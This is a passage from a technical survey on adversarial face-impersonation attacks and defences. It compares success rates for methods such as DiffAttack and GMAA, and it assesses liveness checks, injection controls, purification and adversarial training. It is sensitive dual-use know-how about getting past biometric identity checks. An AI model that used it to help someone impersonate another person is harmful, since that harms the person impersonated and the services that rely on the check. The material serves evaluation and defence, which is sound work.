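Ahmadieh and Karimian tested DiffAttack on 1,000 source faces from CelebA-HQ and 1,000 from FFHQ, another collection of high-quality photographs. They split each set into five groups of 200, used three recognisers as surrogates and scored the results on the fourth, at a stated FAR of 0.01. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on FFHQ and then on CelebA-HQ. The averages are as printed in the two papers.

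| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | 3.20 / 2.10 | 2.20 / 5.61 | 2.10 / 0.80 | 4.90 / 13.60 | 4.31 |
| TIP-IM | 44.86 / 40.02 | 65.36 / 55.57 | 58.03 / 37.90 | 50.47 / 48.07 | 50.04 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 49.40 / 51.25 | 79.31 / 79.22 | 29.91 / 33.90 | 65.49 / 68.66 | 57.14 |
| Adv-CPG | 75.26 / 76.96 | 91.03 / 88.72 | 62.84 / 63.50 | 89.94 / 87.95 | 79.65 |
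| DiffAIM | 82.20 / 80.56 | 91.04 / 90.37 | 68.21 / 64.14 | 94.21 / 93.10 | 82.85 |
| DiffAttack | 87.72 / 89.50 | 93.45 / 93.65 | 62.63 / 62.63 | 94.24 / 95.03 | 84.86 |
| Adv-TGD | 88.80 / 90.60 | 94.60 / 94.80 | 63.40 / 63.40 | 95.40 / 96.20 | 85.90 |

DiffAttack's average of 84.86% is two points above DiffAIM's and five above Adv-CPG's, a portrait generator with an attack built in. On FaceNet, however, it scores 62.63%, below both of them on both collections. Ahmadieh and Karimian's own Adv-TGD has a higher average, but they leave it out of their comparison and call DiffAttack's average the best so far.

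The last two rows are also related. Each of DiffAttack's eight success rates equals the corresponding Adv-TGD rate multiplied by 0.98784, to two decimal places. The DiffAttack paper doesn't explain this, and two separate experiments would almost never produce it. A test on 1,000 pairs can only give multiples of 0.1%. All of Adv-TGD's rates fit that, but seven of DiffAttack's eight don't. The cause is unknown, but the rows shouldn't count as two independent measurements, and DiffAttack's rates need checking against its raw results.

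The two papers give identical rates for the older attacks, and comparisons among those attacks are uncertain too. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* found that the papers on Adv-CPG and DiffAM reported success rates for the same method that differed by up to 23.7 points on one recogniser, with the same images and nominal thresholds. This difference is far larger than the gap between DiffAttack and Adv-CPG. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* also found that the thresholds commonly reused in this field accept between 2.3% and 5.4% of pairs of different people, instead of 1%, when the recogniser receives the whole photograph. The high pass rate of unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs on MobileFace suggests that at least MobileFace's threshold was too lax for these pairs.

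### Why these rates can't be set beside GMAA's

MAA, the version of GMAA that targets a single photograph, averaged a 41% success rate on CelebA-HQ, about half of DiffAttack's. But the two tests used different source faces and targets. Li and colleagues also scored their main results on a photograph of the target that they hadn't used to train the attack, whereas the formulas for DiffAttack and Adv-TGD use the same target photograph for both. This matters because MAA succeeded far less often on photographs it hadn't been trained on.

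No single correction would make the two sets of results comparable, because on CelebA-HQ, TIP-IM's rate on FaceNet is much higher in the table above than in Li and colleagues' test, while its rate on MobileFace is lower. A fair test would run GMAA and DiffAttack on the same pairs and score both on unseen photographs of the targets.

### One successful image per pair

DiffAttack optimises one image for each pair, and Ahmadieh and Karimian report no test of neighbouring latent codes. A success rate of 85% means that 85 of every 100 finished images fool the recogniser. It doesn't measure how far the region of successful images extends around each one, or whether that region is wide enough to include a smile. An image that passes with a margin has successful neighbours, but they may differ from it too slightly for anyone to see.

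The face sequences in the Adv-TGD paper record the progress of the optimisation, from Ben's photograph to the finished attack, and the early faces don't have to succeed. Adv-TGD also reached 90.80% on IR152 and 65.71% on FaceNet with LADN, a collection of photographs that differ widely in make-up, lighting and pose. But the test didn't turn one person's head through a range of angles. Le and Woo's attack, also based on diffusion, adds a fixed surprised expression, so it doesn't produce a range of expressions.

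A trained adapter could still produce continuous families. Gradually changing the random noise ε would gradually change the face. Increasing the adapter's strength from zero would give a smooth path from a reconstruction of Ben to the finished attack, though the first faces on the path would fail as attacks. Neither change corresponds to a feature that a viewer could name.

A closer equivalent to GMAA would keep the adapter fixed and replace Ben's photograph with versions that have ordinary edits to his expression. The adapter was trained on only one photograph of him, so it might fail on a version in which he smiles. If it worked across the whole range of expressions, that would be good evidence for a carried alteration. No published study appears to have tried this.

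### Sweeps of avatars and video

The closest published measurement of a sweep is in *AEGIS* (Wolkiewicz, Pechko et al., 2025), which uses neither an expression-conditioned GAN nor a diffusion model. *AEGIS* altered the surface colours of 3D avatars so that recognisers would no longer match them to the people they show, which is dodging rather than impersonation. The study rendered each of 60 avatars from a 9-by-9 grid of viewpoints, up to about 29 degrees from the front in each direction. The table shows how often held-out recognisers still made the match at a FAR of 0.001, where a match means the attack failed.

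| Limit on colour change | Frontal view matched | Share of all views matched | People matched from at least one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 59% | 98% |
| 0.2, varied by facial region | 1.25% | 10% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The third row shows that a single view can be misleading. The attack fails on about one frontal image in 80, but more than a third of the people can be recognised from at least one angle. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the frontal test uses one reference picture and the grid test uses an average of several.

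At the uniform limit of 0.2, 98% of views succeed, and the attack succeeds from every tested angle for 82% of avatars. If views succeeded independently, that would happen for only about 19%. The failures are therefore concentrated in a minority of avatars, which can't be seen from a pooled success rate.

Wolkiewicz and colleagues also animated ten avatars while the camera moved around them. Only 0.38% of the 11,180 frames passed the threshold on IR152, and seven of the ten people were never matched. In training, the avatars had held a neutral pose while only the viewpoint varied. The alteration moves with the avatar's surface and kept working through expressions absent from training, as a carried alteration should. However, Ben's sweep could have many more gaps than Anna's, because impersonation requires moving his embedding close to a particular person's, whereas Anna's only has to move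 away from that of her unaltered face.

Real video adds another difficulty because a system can combine several frames. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) tested this with alterations designed to stop image generators from copying a person in a video. An alteration optimised for each video, with nothing to keep it consistent over time, gave the strongest protection at first, but filters that smooth the video over time removed nearly all of that protection. A version designed for consistency kept most of its effect. The study didn't test face recognition, but if a separate adapter were trained for each frame of Ben's smile, the alterations might differ between frames and be weakened by the same kind of smoothing.

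### Control, cost and image quality

GMAA and the per-pair attacks suit different uses.

| | GMAA | DiffAttack and Adv-TGD |
|---|---|---|
| Control over expression | Direct, through the AU vector | No separate control |
| New source face, same target | One pass through the generator | A new adapter |
| New target | Retraining the generator | A new adapter |
| Twenty expressions of one face | Twenty passes | Twenty adapters, unless one proves reusable |

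Adv-TGD took an average of 88.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, twenty separately optimised faces would take about 29 minutes, and the dense test proposed earlier for GMAA, with 200 frames for each of 1,000 photographs, about 204 days on one processor. Ahmadieh and Karimian don't report a time for DiffAttack, but a version of Adv-TGD that edited the whole image took 42.4 seconds, and DiffAttack runs fewer rounds.

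For a few images, the adapters may be faster. If GMAA's generator took a day to train for one target (an invented figure), Adv-TGD could make about 980 images in that time.

Image quality is harder to compare between the two approaches because Li and colleagues published only example images for GMAA, while the diffusion papers report FID, SSIM and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as pixel values move further from the original. In its own paper's comparison, DiffAttack has the highest SSIM, 0.961, but the second-worst FID and the second-lowest PSNR. Its PSNR of 24.54 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 15 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with fewer than 6 for TIP-IM.

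The two papers also disagree on whether to use a mask. Ahmadieh and Karimian say that DiffAttack avoids visible edges by editing the whole image. But in the Adv-TGD tests, editing the whole image severely distorted the background. The masked version had a higher success rate on IR152 (91.0% against 88.5%) and a higher PSNR (28.18 against 23.54 decibels). The papers also report different PSNR scores for older attacks. For example, Adv-CPG has a PSNR of 28.23 in one and 29.99 in the other, although its FID and SSIM are identical in both.

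None of these scores measures whom the edited face resembles. Unchanged background can also raise SSIM and PSNR. If half of an Adv-TGD picture were identical to the original, its overall SSIM of 0.981 would mean an SSIM of about 0.962 in the changed half.

Ahmadieh and Karimian say people can't distinguish DiffAttack's faces from genuine photographs, but they report no viewer ratings. Even if viewers agreed, the faces could still look like the wrong person. According to the Adv-TGD paper, the optimisation changes the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the target's. If viewers also thought the result was Anna, the image shouldn't count as a successful attack.

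## What limits these attacks in a deployed face check?

Nearly all published success rates come from comparing image files directly with a photograph of the target. A deployed check usually applies a stricter threshold, takes its own pictures and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Any of these can stop an attack that worked with an image file, so the published rates probably overstate the risk to deployed systems.

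### Stricter thresholds

Li and colleagues measured GMAA at a FAR of 0.01, which lets one in a hundred pairs of strangers pass. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for identity checks in US federal online services, require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as strict. The system may wrongly reject at most 1 in 100 genuine comparisons and must use the same fixed threshold for everybody. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* (2023), the draft of these rules tightened the false match limit from 1 in 1,000, partly because the technology had improved.

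A stricter threshold lowers attackers' success, but by less than it lowers chance matches. Tightening the false acceptance rate (FAR) from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts chance matches tenfold, but the success rate of Le and Woo's surprised faces against IR152 fell by only about a quarter.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tested much stricter thresholds on a related problem. They attacked an anonymiser, a program that replaces a face with an invented one. It uses ArcFace to compute the identity it has to hide, so misleading ArcFace can leave the invented face too similar to the real one. The table shows how often recognisers still matched the anonymised face to the original person, averaged over several attacks and six recognisers.

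| Recogniser used to prepare the attack | FAR of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (white-box) | 20.1% | 14.7% | 7.3% |
| CosFace | 8.5% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| No attack | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.00% |

From the first column to the last, the share of strangers accepted falls to a hundredth, but the CosFace attack's success rate falls only to about a sixth. The drop also depends on the recogniser used for matching. With CosFace as the surrogate, AdaFace's match rate fell from 10.9% to 3.1%, while FaceNet's fell from 5.3% to 0.01%. These figures measure failure to hide someone, not impersonation, so they can't replace GMAA's missing results at strict thresholds.

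Rosberg and colleagues' distance thresholds for ArcFace were 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62. If distance here means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, these are similarities of 0.24, 0.31 and 0.38. Ben's altered photograph, with its invented score of 0.31, would pass at 1 in 1,000, be borderline at 1 in 10,000 and fail at 1 in 100,000. Anna's own second photograph, with a score of 0.62, would pass at all three.

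How far GMAA's success rate would fall at the higher thresholds depends on how widely its scores spread. Suppose an attack's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.24, so that half pass the first threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.08, 19% would pass the second and 4% the third. With a standard deviation of 0.15, 32% would pass the second and 18% the third. Li and colleagues could settle this by publishing the scores behind their success rates.

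An attacker can make up some of the loss by starting with a photograph of someone who already resembles Anna a little, because it needs a smaller alteration. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that, in tests for the US Department of Homeland Security, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for demographically similar pairs than for random strangers. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 could then mean about 1 in 900 for people of similar age, sex and background.

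### In front of a camera

GMAA produces a picture of a whole face, which Ben can't wear. If a check takes its own photograph, he would have to hold up a print or a screen. The camera would record the picture with different colours, some blur and perhaps a reflection, and the software would detect, crop and resize the face again. Li and colleagues tested only digital files, so the effect of these changes on GMAA is unknown. They trained the generator with random resizing and noise, which should help its pictures survive some of the changes, but this training doesn't imitate a printer's inks or the glare on a screen.

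Compression also removes some of the alteration. The common JPEG format splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely than the broad shading. A smile would still be clearly visible, but the alteration that makes the recogniser identify the face as Anna might be lost if much of it is fine detail.

Zhou, Liang and Chen (2020), in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition*, tested a JPEG-based filter among other defences against PGD, a strong white-box attack that adds noise step by step. The attack did not account for the filter. The recogniser rejected 0.7% of the impersonation attempts without the filter and 19% with it. About four-fifths of the attempts therefore still succeeded against compression designed as a defence, and the ordinary compression in a camera app would probably do no better. Compression may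 stop more of the images that only just pass on a recogniser the attacker can't inspect.

Other attacks use alterations that a person can wear. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition* (2021) describes patches that cover part of the face with face-like features, optimised with generative models of real faces, and applies them both physically and to image files. A patch leaves a living person in front of the camera, but it is visibly stuck to the face, so it lacks the natural appearance that is GMAA's main advantage.

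A more basic limit is that an adversarial face is useful mainly when software compares it with Anna and a person compares it with Ben. If nobody looks at the picture, Ben has no reason to look like himself. He needs a photograph of Anna to train the attack, and that photograph, or a generated video of her, would usually match her record far better than an altered picture of Ben. Both comparisons could happen if software checks a submitted photograph against an older one on file, and a clerk later checks it against the man at the counter. Li and colleagues' tests most closely resemble this case if the photograph is submitted as a file. NIST requires training and yearly reassessment for staff who compare faces by eye, but confirming that the picture looks like Ben doesn't reveal a false match with Anna.

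### Testing for a live person

A liveness test is meant to distinguish a living face from a print, screen or mask. Active tests require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive tests only analyse the pictures. For remote checks, NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostors' spoofs get through. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains a newer measure that combines this rate with the rate at which a system rejects genuine users. Both rates matter because a system could stop every spoof by rejecting everybody.

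Liveness products vary widely in performance. The same Homeland Security programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), tested six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems but only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. That passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, in 2.3 seconds. One active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Another missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds.

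MAA, the version of GMAA aimed at one photograph, succeeded in 41% of attempts on average when tested on image files. If the camera did not weaken the attack and the best passive system missed 1.7% of these faces, as it does with other spoofs, about 0.7% of attempts would pass both the liveness check and the face match (0.41 × 0.017), assuming the two tests fail independently. An attacker who could inspect the liveness network might train the generator to fool it as well, which would raise the figure but leave less room for the alteration that imitates Anna. A weaker passive system would stop far fewer attempts.

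### Injected video

Ben can bypass the camera if he can insert a digital file between it and the comparison software. NIST calls this a digital injection attack and notes that comparing faces doesn't prevent it. Liveness tests make this attack harder because the forged video has to pass them too, but NIST doesn't consider them sufficient.

The guidelines therefore require services to look for signs, such as a virtual camera or an emulated phone, that the video doesn't come from a real sensor, and to analyse the images for traces of forgery. Services must test their automated detectors on forged and genuine material and record how many forgeries the detectors miss. The guidelines also recommend that services authenticate the camera and look for the signatures of known image generators. In a video call with a member of staff, the service must ask the user to do unpredictable things, such as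 move an object between the camera and their face.

The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added criteria for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

A continuous family of faces could have a practical advantage over a single picture in an injection attack. If the check requires a smile, GMAA can render one growing frame by frame, which a still photograph can't show. But its AU vector controls only facial muscles, so it can't turn Ben's head, change the light as he moves or draw a hand passing in front of his mouth. Li and colleagues suggest extending the method to pose and lighting, which would remove some of these gaps. Passing a real video of Ben through the generator would supply natural movement, but the generator was trained on separate photographs, and nothing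 in its training keeps the alteration steady between frames.

Forgery detectors are a separate obstacle. GMAA trains its generator to fool its own critic, so another detector may detect traces that this critic missed. The controls on the camera and the device also have the advantage that they don't depend on what the face looks like.

### One match or several

A system that records video must choose whether to accept the user if any frame matches, if most do, or only if all do. The following table compares these rules for five frames, using NIST's limits for a single comparison and a hypothetical attack that succeeds on 20% of frames. It assumes that each frame's result is independent of the others.

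| Rule | A stranger passes | The genuine user fails | The attack passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frame matches | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 67% |
| At least three match | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 5.8% |
| All five match | practically never | 4.9% | 0.03% |

Independence between frames is one extreme. At the other, all five frames would always give the same result, and the attack would pass 20% of the time under all three rules. Real frames lie somewhere in between, and the ten-frame example above showed how much the dependence between frames can change the result for a whole sequence.

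The operator would also adjust the threshold to suit the rule. Under the any-frame rule, keeping a stranger's overall chance of being accepted at 1 in 10,000 would require a chance of about 1 in 50,000 for each frame, which would also make the attack harder. Under the all-frames rule, the operator would probably lower the threshold to avoid rejecting 4.9% of genuine users. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that each rule rejects the same share of genuine users, then measure the attacks again.

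The all-frames rule is the one where Li and colleagues' theorem would matter. If every face in Ben's family matched Anna, he could smile, frown and look surprised without failing. A single gap, where his face did not match hers, would stop him if the system sampled a frame from it. The system is more likely to do so if it requires a range of expressions than if it takes five nearly identical frames of a neutral face.

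A fourth rule, averaging the scores, would suit GMAA better because its training objective also averages over expressions. A family of faces that matched Anna strongly with a neutral expression but failed with a grin could pass on its average score, while a rule requiring every frame to match would reject it.

Repeated attempts work like the any-frame rule. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), the FIDO Alliance's criteria for certifying biometric products, records a limit of five attempts. With five independent tries, each with a 20% chance of success, Ben would have a 67% chance of passing at least once. Submitting the same file would usually give the same result each time, so he gains only if the faces differ. GMAA can supply a new expression in one pass, but the extra attempts add little if success depends almost entirely on Ben's face rather than his expression.

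### Are single-image attacks easier to defend against?

Li and colleagues claim that attacks that produce separate images "can be easily defended", and present a continuous family of images as the stronger alternative. The claim may be right, but they test no defences in the paper or its supplement.

A continuous family of adversarial faces most plausibly helps an attacker against a defence that recognises particular images. A service could reject anything similar to a list of known adversarial pictures, but a new expression might get past that list. Training on a handful of adversarial images might protect against those images but miss others in the family.

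The continuity of these attacks could help the defender as much as the attacker. If GMAA carries nearly the same alteration from one expression to the next, a recogniser that learns to resist it on a few expressions would probably resist it on the rest. A large set of examples from one generator might even make the alteration easier to learn.

A direct test would put MAA, TIP-IM and AMT-GAN through the same defences and compare what share of each method's successful faces still work. It would need the fixed-expression version of MAA, which Li and colleagues also left out, to separate the effect of the family from the effect of looking natural. Without that version, an advantage for MAA could mean only that large, smooth alterations survive filtering better than faint noise.

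### Projecting a face onto a learned manifold

Zhou and colleagues' own defence, A-VAE (adversarial variational autoencoder), addresses a whole region of images. It replaces each incoming face with a similar one that has high probability under the model, and passes only the replacement to the recogniser.

The model judges how probable an image x is with a standard lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

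Here z is a latent code, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for the image x, and p(z) is the distribution for ordinary faces. The first term falls when no code reproduces the image well, for example when the image contains noise not found in real faces. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how unusual the codes are, so it can expose an image that looks like a face but lies in an improbable part of the manifold.

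For each input, A-VAE takes these steps:

1. It shrinks the photograph from 128 by 128 pixels to 32 by 32, which leaves a sixteenth of the pixels and discards most fine alterations.
2. The encoder proposes a range of latent codes, which the method keeps close to those of ordinary faces.
3. The decoder draws 1,000 full-size faces from random codes in that range, each with slightly different details.
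4. The method picks the face whose pixels are closest to the original input and sends it to the recogniser.

The autoencoder A-VAE learns from a discriminator that scores how real its faces look. Most autoencoders learn by reproducing their input pixel by pixel, but Zhou and colleagues dropped that requirement because a model trained to copy everything would also copy an attacker's alteration.

The defence was tested on 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.01. The table shows the share of impersonation attempts that succeeded, calculated from the reported accuracies. In the "unaware" column, the attacker knew the recogniser but not the defence, and in the next column, the attacker knew both. In the last column, the attack altered a latent code instead of pixels.

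| Defence | Genuine pairs rejected, no attack | PGD, attacker unaware | PGD, attacker aware | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 54.9% |
| Adversarial training | 1.9% | 81.0% | 99.0% | 13.3% |
| Feature denoising | 5.0% | 74.0% | 98.0% | 13.3% |
| HGD, a trained denoiser | 5.7% | 35.3% | 28.7% | 45.7% |
| A-VAE | 7.3% | 4.0% | 40.6% | 31.3% |

A-VAE stopped nearly all the pixel attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Once the attacker adapted to it, impersonation succeeded ten times as often. The defence also rejected 7.3% of genuine pairs, nine times as many as the undefended recogniser. That is far above NIST's limit of 1%, even though NIST also requires a much lower false match rate. A-VAE rejected every unaltered pair of strangers, so an operator could lower the threshold to accept more genuine users, but more attacks would then pass.

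The awareness test probably underestimates an attacker who knows the defence. A-VAE chooses one face from a thousand, a step through which an attacker can't compute gradients, so Zhou and colleagues used a smooth approximation. The result for HGD suggests that such adapted attacks weren't at full strength, because the attacker did worse with more knowledge (28.7% against 35.3%). An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge and use the simpler attack, so the true figure for HGD must be at least 35.3%. ComDefend, another defence in the study, shows the same reversal. The 40.6% for A-VAE is therefore best read as a minimum.

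The latent-code attack in the last column is the closest to GMAA, since it also changes the face in ways that look natural. Zhou and colleagues rank A-VAE first here, but their ranking averages impersonation with dodging. For impersonation alone, adversarial training and feature denoising did better, at 13.3% against 31.3% for A-VAE. These figures need some caution, because two of the printed averages in this test, including the one for adversarial training, don't match the numbers they summarise. Some of the latent-code attacks also changed the face noticeably, and where the image no longer shows the original person, failing to restore that person shouldn't count against A-VAE.

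A natural-looking edit can survive projection because the method searches for a probable face close to the input, and a smiling Ben is already a probable face. If the alteration that imitates Anna is broad, such as a slightly wider jaw, much of it will remain at 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking the input further would remove more of it, but at 16 by 16 pixels the output depended very little on the input and showed a different person. Larger inputs preserved both genuine faces and attacks better.

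### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification applies the same idea with a different generator. The defender adds a moderate amount of random noise to the photograph, and a diffusion model removes it. The noise covers the attacker's alteration, and the model fills in details typical of the faces it was trained on.

Noise hides fine patterns much better than broad ones. Averaging a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces independent noise to an eighth of its strength, so a uniform change in brightness across a cheek would stand out about eight times as clearly as a change of the same size in a single pixel. If GMAA relies on broad changes, the noise needed to hide them may also hide parts of Ben's own identity. Faces from DiffAttack and similar methods are a further difficulty, because a diffusion model has already made them plausible by the standards of such models.

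Purification can lead the check to reject genuine users, because every face that the model redraws may end up looking a little less like its owner. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that avoid many of these false rejections by purifying only the images a detector has flagged. But any adversarial face that the detector misses then skips purification, and the detector is most likely to miss natural-looking ones.

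Simple filters can still help. Rosberg and colleagues found that a low-pass filter, which blurs fine detail, weakened adversarial noise without affecting the anonymiser's output. However, defending against attacks that imitate snow or fog required retraining.

### Retraining on adversarial faces

For that retraining, Rosberg and colleagues copied ArcFace and trained the copy to give an attacked photograph nearly the same embedding that the original ArcFace gave the clean one. Other loss terms kept the copy's embeddings of clean photographs in place, which limits the damage to ordinary recognition. A defender could use GMAA in the same way, by generating images of Ben with many expressions, all altered to match Anna, and training the recogniser to place them all near Ben's unaltered photograph.

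The main doubt about adversarial training is whether it protects against attacks outside the training set. Zhou and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on FGSM, a single-step noise attack, and adaptive PGD still succeeded in 99% of impersonation attempts. Xiao and colleagues' image classifiers showed the same weakness. Kilany and Mahfouz describe it as a general weakness of adversarial training, which is also slower because the defender has to generate attacks throughout.

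An attacker using GMAA already has to train a generator for each target, so he can respond to a new recogniser by training again. A convincing evaluation would let him include the hardened recogniser, or a close copy, among the surrogates. Testing only faces made before the recogniser was retrained would overstate the protection. Defenders would also need many targets in their training set, or the recogniser might learn to reject only alterations towards one person, such as Anna.

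### What a semantic certificate would cover

A certificate avoids this race in principle, because it holds against every change of a specified kind. The smoothing certificate described earlier covers small changes in pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. For Ben's clean photograph, it could guarantee that no ordinary change in his smile, up to a certain size, would alter the result.

GMAA's faces fall outside that guarantee if they contain anything besides an ordinary smile. The generator adds its own alteration, and combining the five certified directions might not reproduce it. A certificate for pixel changes would cover the alteration only if it were small, and GMAA doesn't limit its size. Certifying the attacked face wouldn't help, because it would only show that the match with Anna is stable.

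The method is also slow for a login, because each face needs thousands of edited copies. The vote may also lower accuracy on genuine faces when the edits are large. Certification seems more useful for choosing between recognisers before deployment than for judging each face at login.

### Hiding photographs from face search

People can use the same methods to protect photographs they post online. AMT-GAN's make-up and AuraMask's filters are meant to stop a face search from linking a picture to a name. Many of the obstacles above don't arise, because the search service collects ordinary image files instead of using a live camera. Cropping and compression can still weaken the protection, and so can a different threshold. Recalibrating the threshold more than halved AMT-GAN's success rate in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*.

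A face search returns a list of candidates, so a photograph of Ben altered to match Anna could still match Ben. The change protects him only if his own name drops off the list. If Anna is a real person in the database, the altered photograph may also lead an investigator to her, so an invented target would be safer.

The rule for combining several images now works against the person being protected. If each of Ben's ten photographs has a 90% chance of going unmatched in a search, and the chances are independent, all ten go unmatched only 35% of the time. One match may be enough to identify him, so a single old photograph that he never altered could undo the protection of all the others.

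The search service also gains an advantage as time passes. Ben has to choose an alteration before he posts the picture, and he can't change the copies that others have saved. The service can replace its recogniser next year and search its saved copies again. If a photograph had an 80% chance of escaping each new recogniser, independently of the others, it would have only a 33% chance of escaping five in a row. Alterations that exploit a weakness common to many recognisers would work for longer, but nobody can test a photograph against future recognisers.

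The service could also train against a particular protection tool. If the tool is public, the service can run it on photographs of people it can already name, and get as many matched pairs of clean and protected faces as it needs. Rosberg and colleagues' retraining scheme requires such pairs. They used it to keep an anonymiser from leaking identities, but a search company could use it to recover identities.
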